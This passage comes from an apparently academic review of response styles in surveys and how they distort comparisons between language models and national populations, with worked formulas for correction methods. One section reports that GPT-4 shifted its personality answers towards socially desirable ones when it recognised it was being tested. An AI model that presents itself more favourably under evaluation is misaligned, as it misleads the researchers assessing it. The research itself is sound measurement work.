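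Reynolds, Diamantopoulos and Simintiras (2006), in *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons*, also found that national differences in style changed with the question format, which makes it hard to describe a country as simply "acquiescent". This matters for comparisons with models because the ESS includes the same 21 PVQ items, and a model and a country that both agree readily with statements may not share a style on those items.

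Some researchers have proposed that the separate styles reflect one general response style, a tendency to either amplify or moderate one's answers. Smith and colleagues report that He and colleagues (2014) found both more acquiescence and more extreme responding in "monumentalist" cultures, which value pride and an unchanging self. Smith and colleagues' own results only partly support this idea, because the two styles were positively correlated on the PVQ but independent on the agreement scale.

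If response style is error, a model's resemblance to a country in style is an artefact that a comparison of values should remove. If style is part of culture, the resemblance may be worth reporting, because the model answers questions in a way that people there would recognise. But it would still be a resemblance in communication, not values. A model could soften its disagreement as many people in a harmony-minded country do and still differ greatly from them on abortion or religion.

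The cultural view also makes removing style riskier. If people who value harmony agree more, subtracting their agreement may remove part of the value the researcher wanted to measure. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend estimating response styles in every cross-cultural study, but deciding whether to discount them based on the study's topic. That reasoning is harder to apply to a model. The evidence linking agreement to harmony in people comes from data on how they see themselves, whereas a model's tendency to agree could come from training on human feedback and have no connection with valuing harmony.

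### How closely style follows national wealth

Acquiescence is lower in richer countries. In Van Dijk and colleagues' analysis, its median correlation with the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income, was -.52 across eight ISSP questionnaires. Fischer and colleagues built an acquiescence index for 41 countries by averaging at least three measures for each. The index correlated at -.55 with human development and -.39 with national income per head. It was also lower in countries with more civil liberties (-.52) and in those that scored higher on one measure of democratisation (-.63). Acquiescence is therefore negatively correlated with several of the traits that make up the WEIRD label.

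The evidence is divided on whether extreme responding varies with a country's wealth and development. Van Dijk and colleagues found a correlation of only -.21 with human development and none with a broader measure of affluence, but their countries were mostly European, which leaves less room for a contrast between rich and poor. Studies that include more poor countries tend to find such a contrast, as Meisenberg and Williams did with the WVS and Mõttus and colleagues with their African samples.

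Mõttus and colleagues also found that students in richer countries rated themselves as less conscientious, with a correlation of -.71 between the samples' average ratings and national income per head. After the researchers adjusted for extreme and neutral responding, the correlation weakened to -.33 and was no longer statistically significant. Much of the apparent link may therefore have come from how students used the scale. However, this result covers only one trait in 22 student samples, and the adjustment could also have removed some real differences that were correlated with response style.

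These correlations are weaker than the .85 that Atari and colleagues found between a nation's human development and a model's similarity to it. If that similarity depended only on how little a nation's people acquiesce, it would correlate with human development at about .55, based on Fischer and colleagues' figure. Their index is an imperfect measure, though, and a better one might show a stronger link. If each country's index averaged ten measures, its reliability would be .52 by the formula given earlier, and correcting for that would raise the correlation to about .77. So acquiescence could in principle produce much of the wealth pattern, but only on the unrealistic assumption that the model's and the nations' opinions make no difference.

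Response style explains the "Western" part of the pattern less well. Japan, Hong Kong and South Korea are rich, and at least some evidence places each among the most moderate in their use of scales. A model that resembled rich countries only because it agreed little and avoided the end points should be close to these three as well. Yet the nearest countries in Atari and colleagues' and Tao and colleagues' studies were nearly all Western. The main exception was Uruguay, in a region where Harzing found mostly high acquiescence. Qi and colleagues also found that being Western predicted closeness to a model when income was held constant.

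A strong tendency to agree with survey statements (acquiescence) would move a model's average answers towards those of poorer countries, and a weak one towards those of rich countries.

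## What response styles models show

Researchers have looked for response styles in models mainly with personality tests and workplace questionnaires, and less often with values surveys. They found that models differ in whether they lean towards agreeing or disagreeing, but almost all avoid the ends of the scale when they role-play a survey respondent.

### Preference for one end of the scale

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested whether models respond to what a statement means or simply favour high or low numbers. They gave 56 models a personality test of 300 statements with five answer options, and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. The test measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, and each trait has roughly equal numbers of forward-keyed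 and reverse-keyed statements. For example, agreeing with "I worry about things" (forward-keyed) raises the neuroticism score, while agreeing with "I keep my cool" (reverse-keyed) lowers it.

They describe respondent $i$'s answer to item $j$ as

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $m$ is the scale's midpoint, $\theta_i$ is the respondent's level of the trait, $b_i$ is a bias towards high or low numbers, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random noise. The sign $k_j$ is $+1$ for forward-keyed items and $-1$ for reverse-keyed ones. Averaging over many items removes most of the noise, so the respondent's mean answers to the two kinds of item are approximately

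$$\bar R_{f,i} = \theta_i + b_i,\qquad \bar R_{r,i} = 2m - \theta_i + b_i$$

A higher trait level raises the forward-keyed mean and lowers the reverse-keyed one, whereas a bias moves both in the same direction. If trait and bias are independent across respondents, the covariance of the two means is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\bar R_f,\bar R_r) = \sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$$

The two means therefore correlate positively if respondents differ more in bias than in the trait, and negatively if they differ more in the trait. Each mean has a variance of $\sigma_\theta^2+\sigma_b^2$, so the correlation $\rho$ also gives the share of the variance that comes from bias:

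$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2-\sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_\theta^2},\qquad \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2+\sigma_b^2} = \frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

The correlation ran from -.69 (agreeableness) to -.82 (neuroticism) among people, and from +.61 (agreeableness) to +.81 (extraversion) among models. Bias thus accounted for 9% to 16% of the variance between people and 81% to 90% of the variance between models. Five models, most of them small, gave the same number for every statement, but the correlations among models stayed between +.55 and +.74 without them. Dropping reverse-keyed items that contain a negation, which models handle unreliably, also made little difference.

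These percentages measure how much of the variation between models comes from bias, not how biased any one model is. Suppose people's trait levels have a standard deviation of 0.6 and their biases have a standard deviation of 0.25. Bias then accounts for 15% of the variance. If models' biases vary just as much but their trait levels have a standard deviation of only 0.1, the share rises to 86%, although the models are no more biased than the people. Midpoint responding could help raise the share, since it shrinks the trait's effect on the answers. Meyer and colleagues did not measure midpoint or extreme responding. Their correlation also can't detect a bias that all models share equally, because a constant adds nothing to the variance.

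The same equations estimate each respondent's bias as the average of the two means, minus the midpoint. A model that averages 4.0 on forward-keyed items and 3.4 on reverse-keyed ones has a bias of +0.7 and a trait level of only 3.3. Meyer and colleagues found that some models were biased towards high numbers and others towards low ones. They think sycophancy, a trained tendency to please the user, is an unlikely cause because it should push all models towards agreement.

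Because its direction differs between models, response bias is also a poor explanation for their closeness to Western countries. If it determined which country a model resembled, models with opposite biases should resemble different countries, but most published comparisons place models near the same ones.

Larger open models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones, and the correlation with size was not significant for any trait. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, were less biased than the open ones. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Over a wider set of tests, the average absolute bias was 0.23 for proprietary models, 0.48 for open ones and 0.09 for the average person. The human figure is low partly because averaging many people's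 answers cancels out individual biases in opposite directions.

The wider set came from 24 tests of attitudes to risk, some of which asked respondents to choose between gambles instead of rating statements. Across all 29 tests, models' answers were less consistent the more reverse-keyed items a test had (r = -.95, compared with -.41 in people). On tests with few or no such items, models' answers had reliability scores of .85 to .96, which researchers would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait. On balanced tests, their consistency fell to about zero. If a survey's statements all point the same way, a model that only tends to choose one end of the scale could therefore seem to hold a firm attitude.

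It is unclear how far this carries over to values. Meyer and colleagues tested only personality and risk, and statements such as "I like to go to parties" make little sense for a model without a body. GPT-4o-mini rated bribery and abortion very differently, which suggests that models may have more definite positions on these issues.

Within a single model, the pattern can look much like the one in people. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had models answer as various Lithuanian employees, and forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items correlated negatively in all 31 models they checked. This is compatible with the positive correlation between models. The employees' profiles varied the attitudes in each model's answers, while the model's own bias stayed much the same from one employee to the next and so added little variance.

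### Agreeing and disagreeing

An early study found no consistent acquiescence in models. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, reworded 176 questions from American opinion surveys to invite agreement, for example by starting with "Wouldn't you agree that". They tested nine versions of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. None reproduced all five human response biases in the study, and all changed their answers in response to typos, which people mostly ignore. A model's similarity to the American public also did not reliably predict whether it showed human-like biases.

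In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Daniel Braun tested five newer models with clearer wording than "Wouldn't you agree", to which both "yes" and "no" can mean agreement. One version of each question offered two neutral options, such as "valid" and "void" for a contract clause. Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether it disagreed. All the texts were legal ones in English, German or Polish, though some tasks were about language rather than law.

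In English, changing the neutral question to a yes/no question increased the number of answers equivalent to the second option by 31% to 203%. GPT-4o's count, for example, rose from 1,265 to 2,145 out of 3,394. When asked whether they disagreed, four of the five models also gave more "no" answers than the neutral-question baseline. Braun concluded that models lean towards "no" in English whether it means agreement or disagreement, but found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

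The second part of that conclusion depends on the baseline. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means that the clause is valid, so a model's "no" answers should be compared with its "valid" answers in the neutral version, not its "void" ones. By this comparison, GPT-4o answered "no" too rarely rather than too often, since it chose "valid" 2,129 times in the neutral version but answered "no" to the disagreement question only 1,476 times.

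Reverse keying suggests a simpler check. A consistent respondent answers "yes" to exactly one of "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?", so half of its answers to the pair are "yes". Braun's published counts give these shares:

| Model | English | German | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 48% | 64% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 60% | 43% | 58% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 64% | 58% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 67% | 81% |
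| GPT-4o | 49% | 50% | 66% |

Most of the shares are above 50%, which looks more like acquiescence than a preference for "no". Llama 3.3 70B must have answered "yes" to both questions for at least 1,020 of the 3,394 English items. Some of these answers could reflect trouble with the word "disagree" rather than a readiness to agree. Differences between languages are hard to interpret because each language had its own texts and tasks. Questions about contract clauses also have correct answers, unlike most questions about values.

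Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė measured acquiescence in 37 more recent models. They gave each model the profiles of 100 real Lithuanian employees, including details such as age, education and job. The model then answered 68 workplace questions in Lithuanian as each employee. The researchers averaged the raw answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items so that the attitude itself cancelled out, and compared the result with real answers from 263 employees.

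On average, the models agreed more than people did, by 0.24 standard deviations, measured across the employees. The difference was positive for 29 models and ranged from -0.54 for Claude Sonnet 5 to +1.26 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. All six Anthropic models agreed less than people did, while GPT-5.4 (+0.89) and GPT-5.5 (+0.69) agreed considerably more. These results fit Meyer and colleagues' finding that models' biases go in both directions.

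The average raw answer over all items is the crudest index of acquiescence, and it can mislead. The models' average was 0.49 points lower than people's, so a researcher who relied on it would have concluded that models agree less than people.

Models differ in acquiescence about as much as countries do. In Villar's figures, the standard deviation between countries is 0.29 to 0.50 times that within them. For the 37 models in *Plausible but Not Valid*, the standard deviation between models is 0.39 on roughly the same scale. The comparison is loose, because the questionnaires differ and the within-country spread comes from a single Lithuanian sample. Still, it suggests that models don't share a level of acquiescence that could make them all resemble the same nation.

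### Midpoints and end points

All 37 models chose end points less often than the employees did, by 12 to 27 percentage points, and midpoints more often, by 5 to 29 points. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), a later audit, found that end points made up 27% of people's answers but 2.4% of GPT-5.4 mini's. It also found that every model distinguished less sharply than people did between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed statements.

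The models did this despite an instruction to use the full scale, which Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had added because several models kept choosing the middle in early trials. It is hard to infer how someone feels about a reorganisation at work from a profile of their age, education and job, so a moderate answer is often the safest guess. Some of the apparent preference for the middle may therefore be caution about an unknown person, which might disappear when a model answers without a persona.

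Within one questionnaire, the models' answers had a standard deviation of 0.79 points, against 1.19 for the employees. If stretch alone explained the difference, the models' stretch would be about 0.66 of the employees'. Such a model could score closer to a country that disagrees with it on everything than to one that shares all its opinions, but only if the second country's stretch exceeded the first's by more than 1.32 on the same scale. Villar's figures suggest that countries typically differ by only about a tenth. Compression of this size is more likely to change the order of countries with similar opinions than to match a model with a country that holds opposite ones.

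The best evidence for the WVS comes from an experiment on its answer scales. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) asked nine models 62 WVS questions, repeating each version of a question 25 times. They added a middle option to scales that lacked one and removed it from scales that had one. With a middle option, the average answers of Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral 7B moved towards the centre on every type of scale. The average answers of all nine models did so when a four-point scale became a five-point one.

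Eight of the nine models also chose the middle of an eleven-point scale significantly more often than they would have if their answers were evenly spread. This alone is weak evidence of a response style, since a respondent with moderate opinions would also choose the middle often. The cultural map's ten-point items have no middle option, so a model with this preference could only favour 5 or 6.

Rupprecht and colleagues also looked for opinion floating, in which respondents without an opinion move to the middle option when "don't know" is removed. Some smaller models moved slightly toward the middle, but the larger ones hardly changed. Reversing the order of the options affected all nine models, and Khan and colleagues saw a similar effect in the models they tested.

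Researchers often cite the narrow spread of models' answers under persona prompts as a sign that models avoid extreme answers. Abels and colleagues compared the variance of simulated and real WVS answers in ten countries, using twelve models from families such as GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4. The simulated answers varied much less than people's when the prompt named only a country. Personas built from the values of real respondents widened the spread, but it was still much narrower than people's.

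The low variance between simulated respondents shows that models make the people of a country too alike, but it doesn't show that the models favor midpoint answers. If a model rates God's importance as 10 for every simulated Ghanaian, the variance is zero even though every answer is at the end of the scale.

Sampling settings can also produce what looks like a response style. Raising a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks its words, flattens the probabilities of the answers and, as Abels and colleagues point out, tends to pull the average towards the centre. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model gives the options 1 to 5 probabilities of 70%, 20%, 6%, 3% and 1%, for an average of 1.45. At a temperature of 2, the average rises to 2.03. Two studies of the same model could therefore report different amounts of midpoint responding because they used different temperatures.

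### The language of the questionnaire

If a model learns national answering habits along with a language, its response style should change with the language of the questionnaire. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested 30 of their profiles in both Lithuanian and English. The models' average answer to an item differed by 0.26 points between languages, about five times the difference between two runs in the same language. The gap ranged from 0.13 points for GPT-5.4 mini to 0.80 for a version of Grok 4.1 Fast. The gap could come from a change in style, but a translation can also change what a statement means, and the figures don't separate the two.

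*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared models' predictions for 90 societies with survey answers about how appropriate various behaviours are. With English prompts, the predictions varied too little between societies. Prompting in local languages reduced this shortfall by 22% to 69%. When the researchers combined four societies with four languages, the extra variation matched the real differences better than the variation from English prompts did for two models, but not for two others. Changing the language can therefore make a model's answers more varied without making them more like those of the language's speakers.

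### Looking good and claiming feelings

Social desirability is easy to mistake for acquiescence when the desirable answer is "agree". In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), Salecha, Ireland and colleagues tried to separate them by giving models a 100-item personality test in batches of different sizes. When GPT-4 received 20 questions at a time instead of one, its scores moved towards the desirable end by 0.82 points on average, or 1.20 human standard deviations. Its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Telling the model that it was taking a personality test had about the same effect as showing it five questions at once.

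The researchers then rewrote the test to reverse-key every item. Acquiescence would now lower the scores on the four desirable traits, but the scores still moved in the desirable direction, by 0.37 points. Acquiescence therefore can't explain the whole effect. It may explain why the shift became smaller, although the rewritten items contained negations, which could also have confused the model.

Meyer and colleagues' equation counts social desirability as part of the trait, because a respondent who wants to seem calm will reject "I worry about things" and accept "I keep my cool", as a calm respondent would. Meyer and colleagues also presented each item in a separate conversation, the condition in which Salecha and colleagues found the least social desirability bias. Comparisons with countries may also depend on whether items are presented separately, since a model given a whole block of moral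 questions could give more socially acceptable answers than one given them one at a time.

Other tendencies appear across many questionnaires. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects such as personality, values and well-being. They summarised each questionnaire as one score per model and looked for patterns across the scores. One component accounted for 47.1% of the variance between models, and the next largest for 12.0%.

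Models that scored high on this component agreed more with items about emotional overwhelm and friendship at work and less with items about impulsivity and loneliness, so the component is not just a preference for high numbers. Human raters judged 289 items for qualities such as how much they described inner experience and how socially desirable it was to agree with them. High-scoring models tended to agree more with items about inner experience and less with items where agreement was socially desirable. But all the ratings together explained only 22.1% of the variation between items.

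Models disagreed less about experiences such as inner speech and empathy when Plisiecki and colleagues told them to answer as a typical human. A model that denies having feelings can still describe a person's. Tao and colleagues' "average human being" prompt may therefore have reduced this source of variation, but it is unclear whose values the model treats as average.

### Models' styles and national styles

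Human response styles carry over at least partly from one questionnaire to another. Smith and colleagues found this for extreme responding, though not for acquiescence. Meyer and colleagues found that directional bias in models was stable within a questionnaire but less so between questionnaires and choice tasks. Many models thus have a response style in the limited sense that their bias is repeatable on a particular kind of test.

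Models' response styles only weakly resemble those of any nation. Compared with the Lithuanian employees, the average model in *Plausible but Not Valid* chose end points 22 percentage points less often and midpoints 17 points more often. On five-point items, by the earlier formula $1 + E - M$, this put its answers 0.39 points closer to the middle, about three to four times the standard deviation between countries implied by Villar's figures. The estimate is rough because 17 of the 68 items had seven options. Lithuanians already chose the midpoint often in Harzing's survey, so few nations, if any, are likely to answer as mildly as these models did. The closest include Japan and South Korea, which are not the countries models usually resemble most.

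Models also give extreme answers to some questions. In Nguyen and Ahmad's tests, for example, four models consistently gave homosexuality the highest possible rating. A person who avoids the ends of a scale tends to do so on most subjects, but these models chose the end on one of the moral questions on which countries differ most. The mildness models show when playing Lithuanian employees is therefore a poor guide to how they answer a values survey.

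## Corrections for response style, and what they do when one respondent is a model

Survey researchers have several ways of correcting for response styles, which they designed for samples of hundreds or thousands of people. When researchers compare a single model with thousands of people from different nations, some of these corrections still work, but others mislead or can't be calculated.

### Centring

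Centring subtracts a respondent's own average answer from each of their answers:

$$c_q = a_q - \bar a$$

Schwartz uses a version of this for his value tests. The researcher averages the items for each value, then subtracts the person's average over all the items. Someone who averages 5.5 on security and 5.0 overall scores +0.5, and so does someone who averages 4.0 on security and 3.5 overall. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) explain in *Deflecting the Value Compass* that this fits his theory, in which a value's importance depends on how it compares with the person's other values.

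The earlier formula for stretch and shift, $a = M + k(o-M) + s$, shows what centring removes. With $\bar o$ as the respondent's average opinion over all the items, the centred answer is

$$c_q = k\,(o_q - \bar o)$$

Centring removes the shift $s$, so it corrects for acquiescence that raises every answer equally, but it does not remove the stretch $k$. In the worked example, every profile averages 3, so after centring the model is still 1.2 points from country A and 0.6 from country C.

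Centring also removes the average opinion $\bar o$, which may be real. Fischer and Milfont (2010), in *Standardization in psychological research*, give the example of an emotional person who often laughs and cries and a calm person who seldom does either. Centring can give them the same scores. They add that it could also suggest that a mouse has a longer tail than an elephant, because the mouse's tail is longer relative to its body.

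Another problem is that centred scores sum to zero, so a person who scores higher on one value must score lower on others. If a test has $k$ scores with equal variances, the average correlation between them is $-1/(k-1)$ whatever people think, or -.11 for ten values. Fischer and Milfont centred the answers of 150 students to a 50-item personality test, and only two of the five personality factors still matched those in the raw data by the usual standard. Fischer (2004), in *Standardization to Account for Cross-Cultural Response Bias*, likewise concluded that results from standardised data are ambiguous.

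Values researchers still routinely centre scores, but with some caution. Schwartz's manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data* (2016), specifies which analyses should use centred scores and which should not, and *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* repeats its tests with uncentred scores as a check.

A closeness score doesn't depend on correlations between values across respondents, so the sum-to-zero problem matters less when one respondent is a model, but losing the overall level matters more. After centring, a model that rates every person in the PVQ as "a little like me" is identical to a nation that rates every one as "very much like me". If a developer has trained a model to play down having goals of its own, centring would hide the effect of that training.

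Centring also works badly on a questionnaire with mixed formats, such as the WVS. Suppose half the items are agreement statements and a respondent adds half a point to each of those. The respondent's average rises by 0.25, so after centring the agreement items are still 0.25 too high and the others are now 0.25 too low. Centring each format separately avoids this if there are enough items of each kind.

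Refusals cause a similar error. If a model would have averaged 5 over ten questions but refuses two that it would have answered with a 9, its average falls to 4, so each of its other centred scores rises by one point. The researcher should therefore calculate the countries' averages over the same eight questions.

### Within-respondent standardisation

Within-respondent standardisation goes one step further and divides the centred answers by the spread of the respondent's own answers:

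$$z_q = \frac{a_q-\bar a}{\sigma_a} = \frac{o_q-\bar o}{\sigma_o}$$

Here $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of the respondent's answers across items, and $\sigma_o$ is that of the opinions behind them. The second equality holds for any positive stretch, as long as no answer is cut off at the end of the scale. Standardisation therefore removes both shift and stretch, and reverses the result of the worked example.

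| | Raw answers | Centred | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 3.4 and 2.6 | +0.4 and -0.4 | +1 and -1 |
| Country A | 4.6 and 1.4 | +1.6 and -1.6 | +1 and -1 |
| Country C | 2.8 and 3.2 | -0.2 and +0.2 | -1 and +1 |
| Model's distance from A | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Model's distance from C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2 |

After standardisation, the model's answers are identical to country A's and opposite to country C's. This is correct here because the example assumed that A's answers were extreme only because of response style. If people in A really held their views four times as strongly as the model, standardisation would give the same result and erase that difference.

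Researchers can easily read too much into this correction. In *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste—sound correspondences in AI-generated music*, Spanio, Zampini and colleagues (2026) asked 361 people in Argentina, Italy and Japan to rate AI-generated music on descriptors such as "sweet", "sad" and "cold". Overall ratings differed between the countries, but not after the researchers standardised each person's 36 ratings. They concluded that much of the apparent difference came from scale use. But standardisation gives every participant an average of zero, so the difference in overall level would have disappeared whatever its cause. Participants from different countries still differed in which descriptors they applied to which music. This finding is more informative, because standardisation does not force it.

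Spanio and colleagues also had to drop one participant who gave the same rating every time, because the correction divides by the spread of a person's ratings, which in this case was zero. Losing one person out of 361 hardly matters, but in a study of models it can mean losing the only respondent. Meyer and colleagues found that five of their 56 models gave the same rating every time.

A model whose answers have almost no spread is a bigger problem than one whose answers have none, because the calculation still produces a number. Suppose a model answers 3 to nine questions and, by chance, 4 to the tenth. Its average is 3.1 and its standard deviation is 0.3, so the 4 gets a standardised score of +3, and a random answer looks like the model's strongest view.

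Comparing one model with an average over many people creates another difficulty. A single standardised profile always has a spread of 1, but averaging the profiles of people who disagree produces a flatter one. In a large sample, the spread of the average profile is $\sqrt{\bar r}$, where $\bar r$ is the average correlation between two people's answers across items. If $r$ is the correlation between the model and that average profile, the mean squared difference is

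$$1 + \bar r - 2r\sqrt{\bar r}$$

For a model that correlates perfectly with the country's average profile, this distance equals $(1-\sqrt{\bar r})^2$. It is 0.25 for a country where $\bar r$ is .25, but only 0.09 for one where $\bar r$ is .49. The model therefore looks closer to the country whose people resemble one another more, although it matches the pattern of both countries' averages perfectly. Standardising each country's average profile a second time removes this difference.

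### Corrections based on groups

Fischer classifies these methods by which statistic they use (the mean, the standard deviation or both) and by whose answers are used to calculate it. The table shows Fischer and Milfont's versions that use the mean, applied to a model that is the only member of its group.

| Method | What the researcher subtracts | Result for a single model |
|---|---|---|
| Within-subject | The respondent's average over all items | Centred scores |
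| Within-group | The group's average on each item | Zero on every item |
| Within-culture | The group's average over all items and people | Centred scores |
| Double | The respondent's average, then the group's average on each item | Zero on every item |

The two methods that subtract a group's average on each item set every country's average to zero. They can help researchers study how items relate within countries, but they remove the differences between countries that a ranking needs. Asking the model the questions repeatedly doesn't help, since its average over those runs would still be zero. Putting the model into one of the countries' groups would avoid the zeros, but researchers would have to decide in advance which country it belongs to.

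### Reverse-keyed items and acquiescence factors

Balanced keying is the one correction that works as well for a single model as for a person. With $\bar R_f$ and $\bar R_r$ as a respondent's average raw answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, Meyer and colleagues estimate the trait as

$$\hat\theta = m + \tfrac12\,(\bar R_f - \bar R_r)$$

Subtracting scores on reversed items from scores on the other items cancels any tilt towards agreement, provided that the tilt is the same for both kinds of item and the reversed items really are opposites. The subtraction does not correct for extreme or midpoint responding. If a respondent's true position is $\theta$ and they multiply every answer's distance from the scale midpoint $m$ by $k$, the estimate becomes $m + k(\theta - m)$.

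A researcher comparing individual items needs to centre the raw answers before flipping the reverse-keyed ones. In the earlier example of six statements about religion, half a point of acquiescence turned a correlation of -1 into +0.81 after the flip. Centring before the flip restores the -1. Centring afterwards does nothing, because the bias is by then positive on three items and negative on the other three.

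The questionnaires are the main obstacle. The 21 PVQ items in the ESS all describe people who hold a value, and the ten map items don't ask for agreement. A researcher could write reversed items and put them to a model, but would have no human answers to compare with the model's. Fischer and colleagues note that when all items are worded in the same direction, researchers can't separate acquiescence from extreme responding.

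With enough respondents, a researcher can estimate the tilt as a separate factor:

$$x_{ij} = \tau_j + \lambda_j\theta_i + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

$\tau_j$ is the item's baseline, and $\lambda_j$ is its loading, which measures how strongly the attitude affects the answer. Loadings are positive for forward-keyed items and negative for reverse-keyed ones, whereas the acquiescence factor $b_i$ raises all answers equally. Fischer and Milfont prefer modeling a style directly in this way to subtracting it without knowing its size.

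But the method estimates loadings from how answers vary together across respondents, and a single model is only one respondent. Treating repeated runs as respondents would produce correlations, but these would reflect randomness in one model's replies instead of differences between respondents. Libovický found that such correlations are quite unlike people's. A researcher could take the baselines and loadings from human data and solve for the model's attitude and tilt, but this would assume that each item works the same way in the model as in people.

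### Styles measured on other questions

Another approach measures style on unrelated items and removes its effect from the answers about values. The researcher calculates each person's acquiescence index $A_i$ and extreme responding index $E_i$, then fits a regression for every value item:

$$a_{iq} = \beta_{0q} + \beta_{1q}A_i + \beta_{2q}E_i + e_{iq}$$

The residual $e_{iq}$ is the part of the answer that style doesn't predict. Fischer and Milfont describe a simpler variant that uses the respondent's overall average as the covariate, but this brings back the problem of telling style from real endorsement.

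The regression assumes that people answer the unrelated items and the value items in the same style, and that this style is not related to their values. Neither assumption is safe. Smith and colleagues found that acquiescence on agreement items was barely related to acquiescence on the PVQ. If devout people also tend to agree with statements, removing acquiescence will also remove some real differences in religiosity.

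A researcher can't estimate the slopes $\beta$ from a single model and must borrow them from human data. This is especially risky for extreme responding. Suppose most people in a survey rate God's importance above the middle of the scale. Those who favour end points will then give higher ratings, so $\beta_{2q}$ will be positive, and the correction will raise the rating of a model that avoids end points. If the model gave a mildly secular answer, such as 4 out of 10, correcting for its avoidance of end points should lower the rating, but this correction raises it and makes the model look more religious.

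The researcher also has to measure the style under the same conditions as the values survey. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found different average answers in Lithuanian and English, and Salecha and colleagues found that putting several questions in one prompt changed GPT-4's answers. A model might have a tilt of +0.4 when it answers unrelated items without a role and -0.1 when told to answer as an average human being. Subtracting the first tilt from answers given in the second setting would increase the error from 0.1 to 0.5 points.

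### Separating direction from extremity

The psychologist Ulf Böckenholt proposed treating an answer as the result of several smaller decisions. In a common version of these response trees, a person facing a five-point agreement scale first decides whether to choose the midpoint, then whether to agree or disagree, then whether to do so strongly. If $p_M$ is the probability of choosing the midpoint, $p_A$ of agreeing otherwise and $p_E$ of choosing an end point, then

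$$P(3)=p_M,\quad P(4)=(1-p_M)\,p_A(1-p_E),\quad P(5)=(1-p_M)\,p_A\,p_E$$

The probabilities of 1 and 2 have the same form, with $1-p_A$ in place of $p_A$. The researcher then fits a separate item-response model to each decision. From the pattern of answers, these models estimate how strongly each respondent tends toward a particular choice and how much each item encourages it.

In the worked example, 60% of the model's answers are at the midpoint, but the rest all fall on the same side as country A's. Country C's answers away from the midpoint all fall on the other side.

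| | Midpoint, $p_M$ | Agreement, $p_A$, items 1–3 and 4–6 | End point, $p_E$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.6 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| Country A | 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.6 |
| Country C | 0.8 | 0 and 1 | 0 |

The tree and standardisation give the same result on direction, but the tree keeps the differences in extremity that standardisation removes. It can't explain those differences, though. Treating the first and third decisions as style assumes that moderate opinions don't lead people to choose the midpoint and that strong ones don't lead them to choose the ends, which is hard to believe for questions about God or abortion.

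One advantage of models is that a researcher can ask them the same question many times and estimate the three probabilities directly. But if a model always gives the same reply, the only probabilities that can be estimated are 0 and 1, and the usual logistic version of the method has no finite estimates for these. If the model always chooses the midpoint, it never reaches the decision about agreement, so the tree provides no estimate of whether it leans towards agreeing or disagreeing. The ten-point items on the cultural map have no midpoint and would need a different tree.

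### Anchoring vignettes

*Enhancing the Validity and Cross-cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) proposed measuring how respondents use a rating scale by asking them to rate invented people, described in short passages called anchoring vignettes. Respondents also rate themselves on the same scale.

PISA 2012, an international study of school students, included vignettes to deal with differences in response style between countries. According to *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, one vignette described a teacher who sets mathematics homework every other day and always returns the answers before examinations. Another described a teacher who sets it once a week and never returns the answers in time. Students rated how far they agreed that each teacher was concerned about students' learning.

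The simplest correction replaces a respondent's answer with its position among the vignettes. With two vignettes rated $z_1 < z_2$ and an own answer of $y$, the corrected score is

$$C=\begin{cases}1 & y<z_1\\ 2 & y=z_1\\ 3 & z_1<y<z_2\\ 4 & y=z_2\\ 5 & y>z_2\end{cases}$$

Suppose a survey asks how justifiable abortion is and describes Anna, who would allow it only to save a woman's life, and Boris, who would leave the choice to the woman. A model rates Anna's view 3, Boris's 7 and its own 7, so its corrected score is 4, meaning level with Boris. A person who also rates their own view 7, but rates Anna's 4 and Boris's 9, gets a corrected score of 3 because their view falls between Anna's and Boris's.

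The anchoring vignette method assumes that respondents rate themselves and the vignettes by the same standard, and that they all understand the vignettes in the same way. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* tested both assumptions with people aged 50 and over in eight countries in Africa and Asia, using questions about mobility and cognition. Neither assumption held across countries. People within the same country mostly understood the vignettes alike in India and the African countries other than Tanzania, but not in Tanzania or the other Asian countries.

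How much vignettes change a ranking depends on which aspect of scale use the researcher corrects. When Mõttus and colleagues used vignettes to adjust for extreme and neutral responding, the ranking of samples on conscientiousness changed considerably. A related study, *Comparability of Self-Reported Conscientiousness Across 21 Countries* (2012), used vignettes to adjust for differing standards of what counts as conscientious, and the ranking hardly changed. The two results are compatible because people can agree on how conscientious someone is and still differ in how readily they use the ends of the scale.

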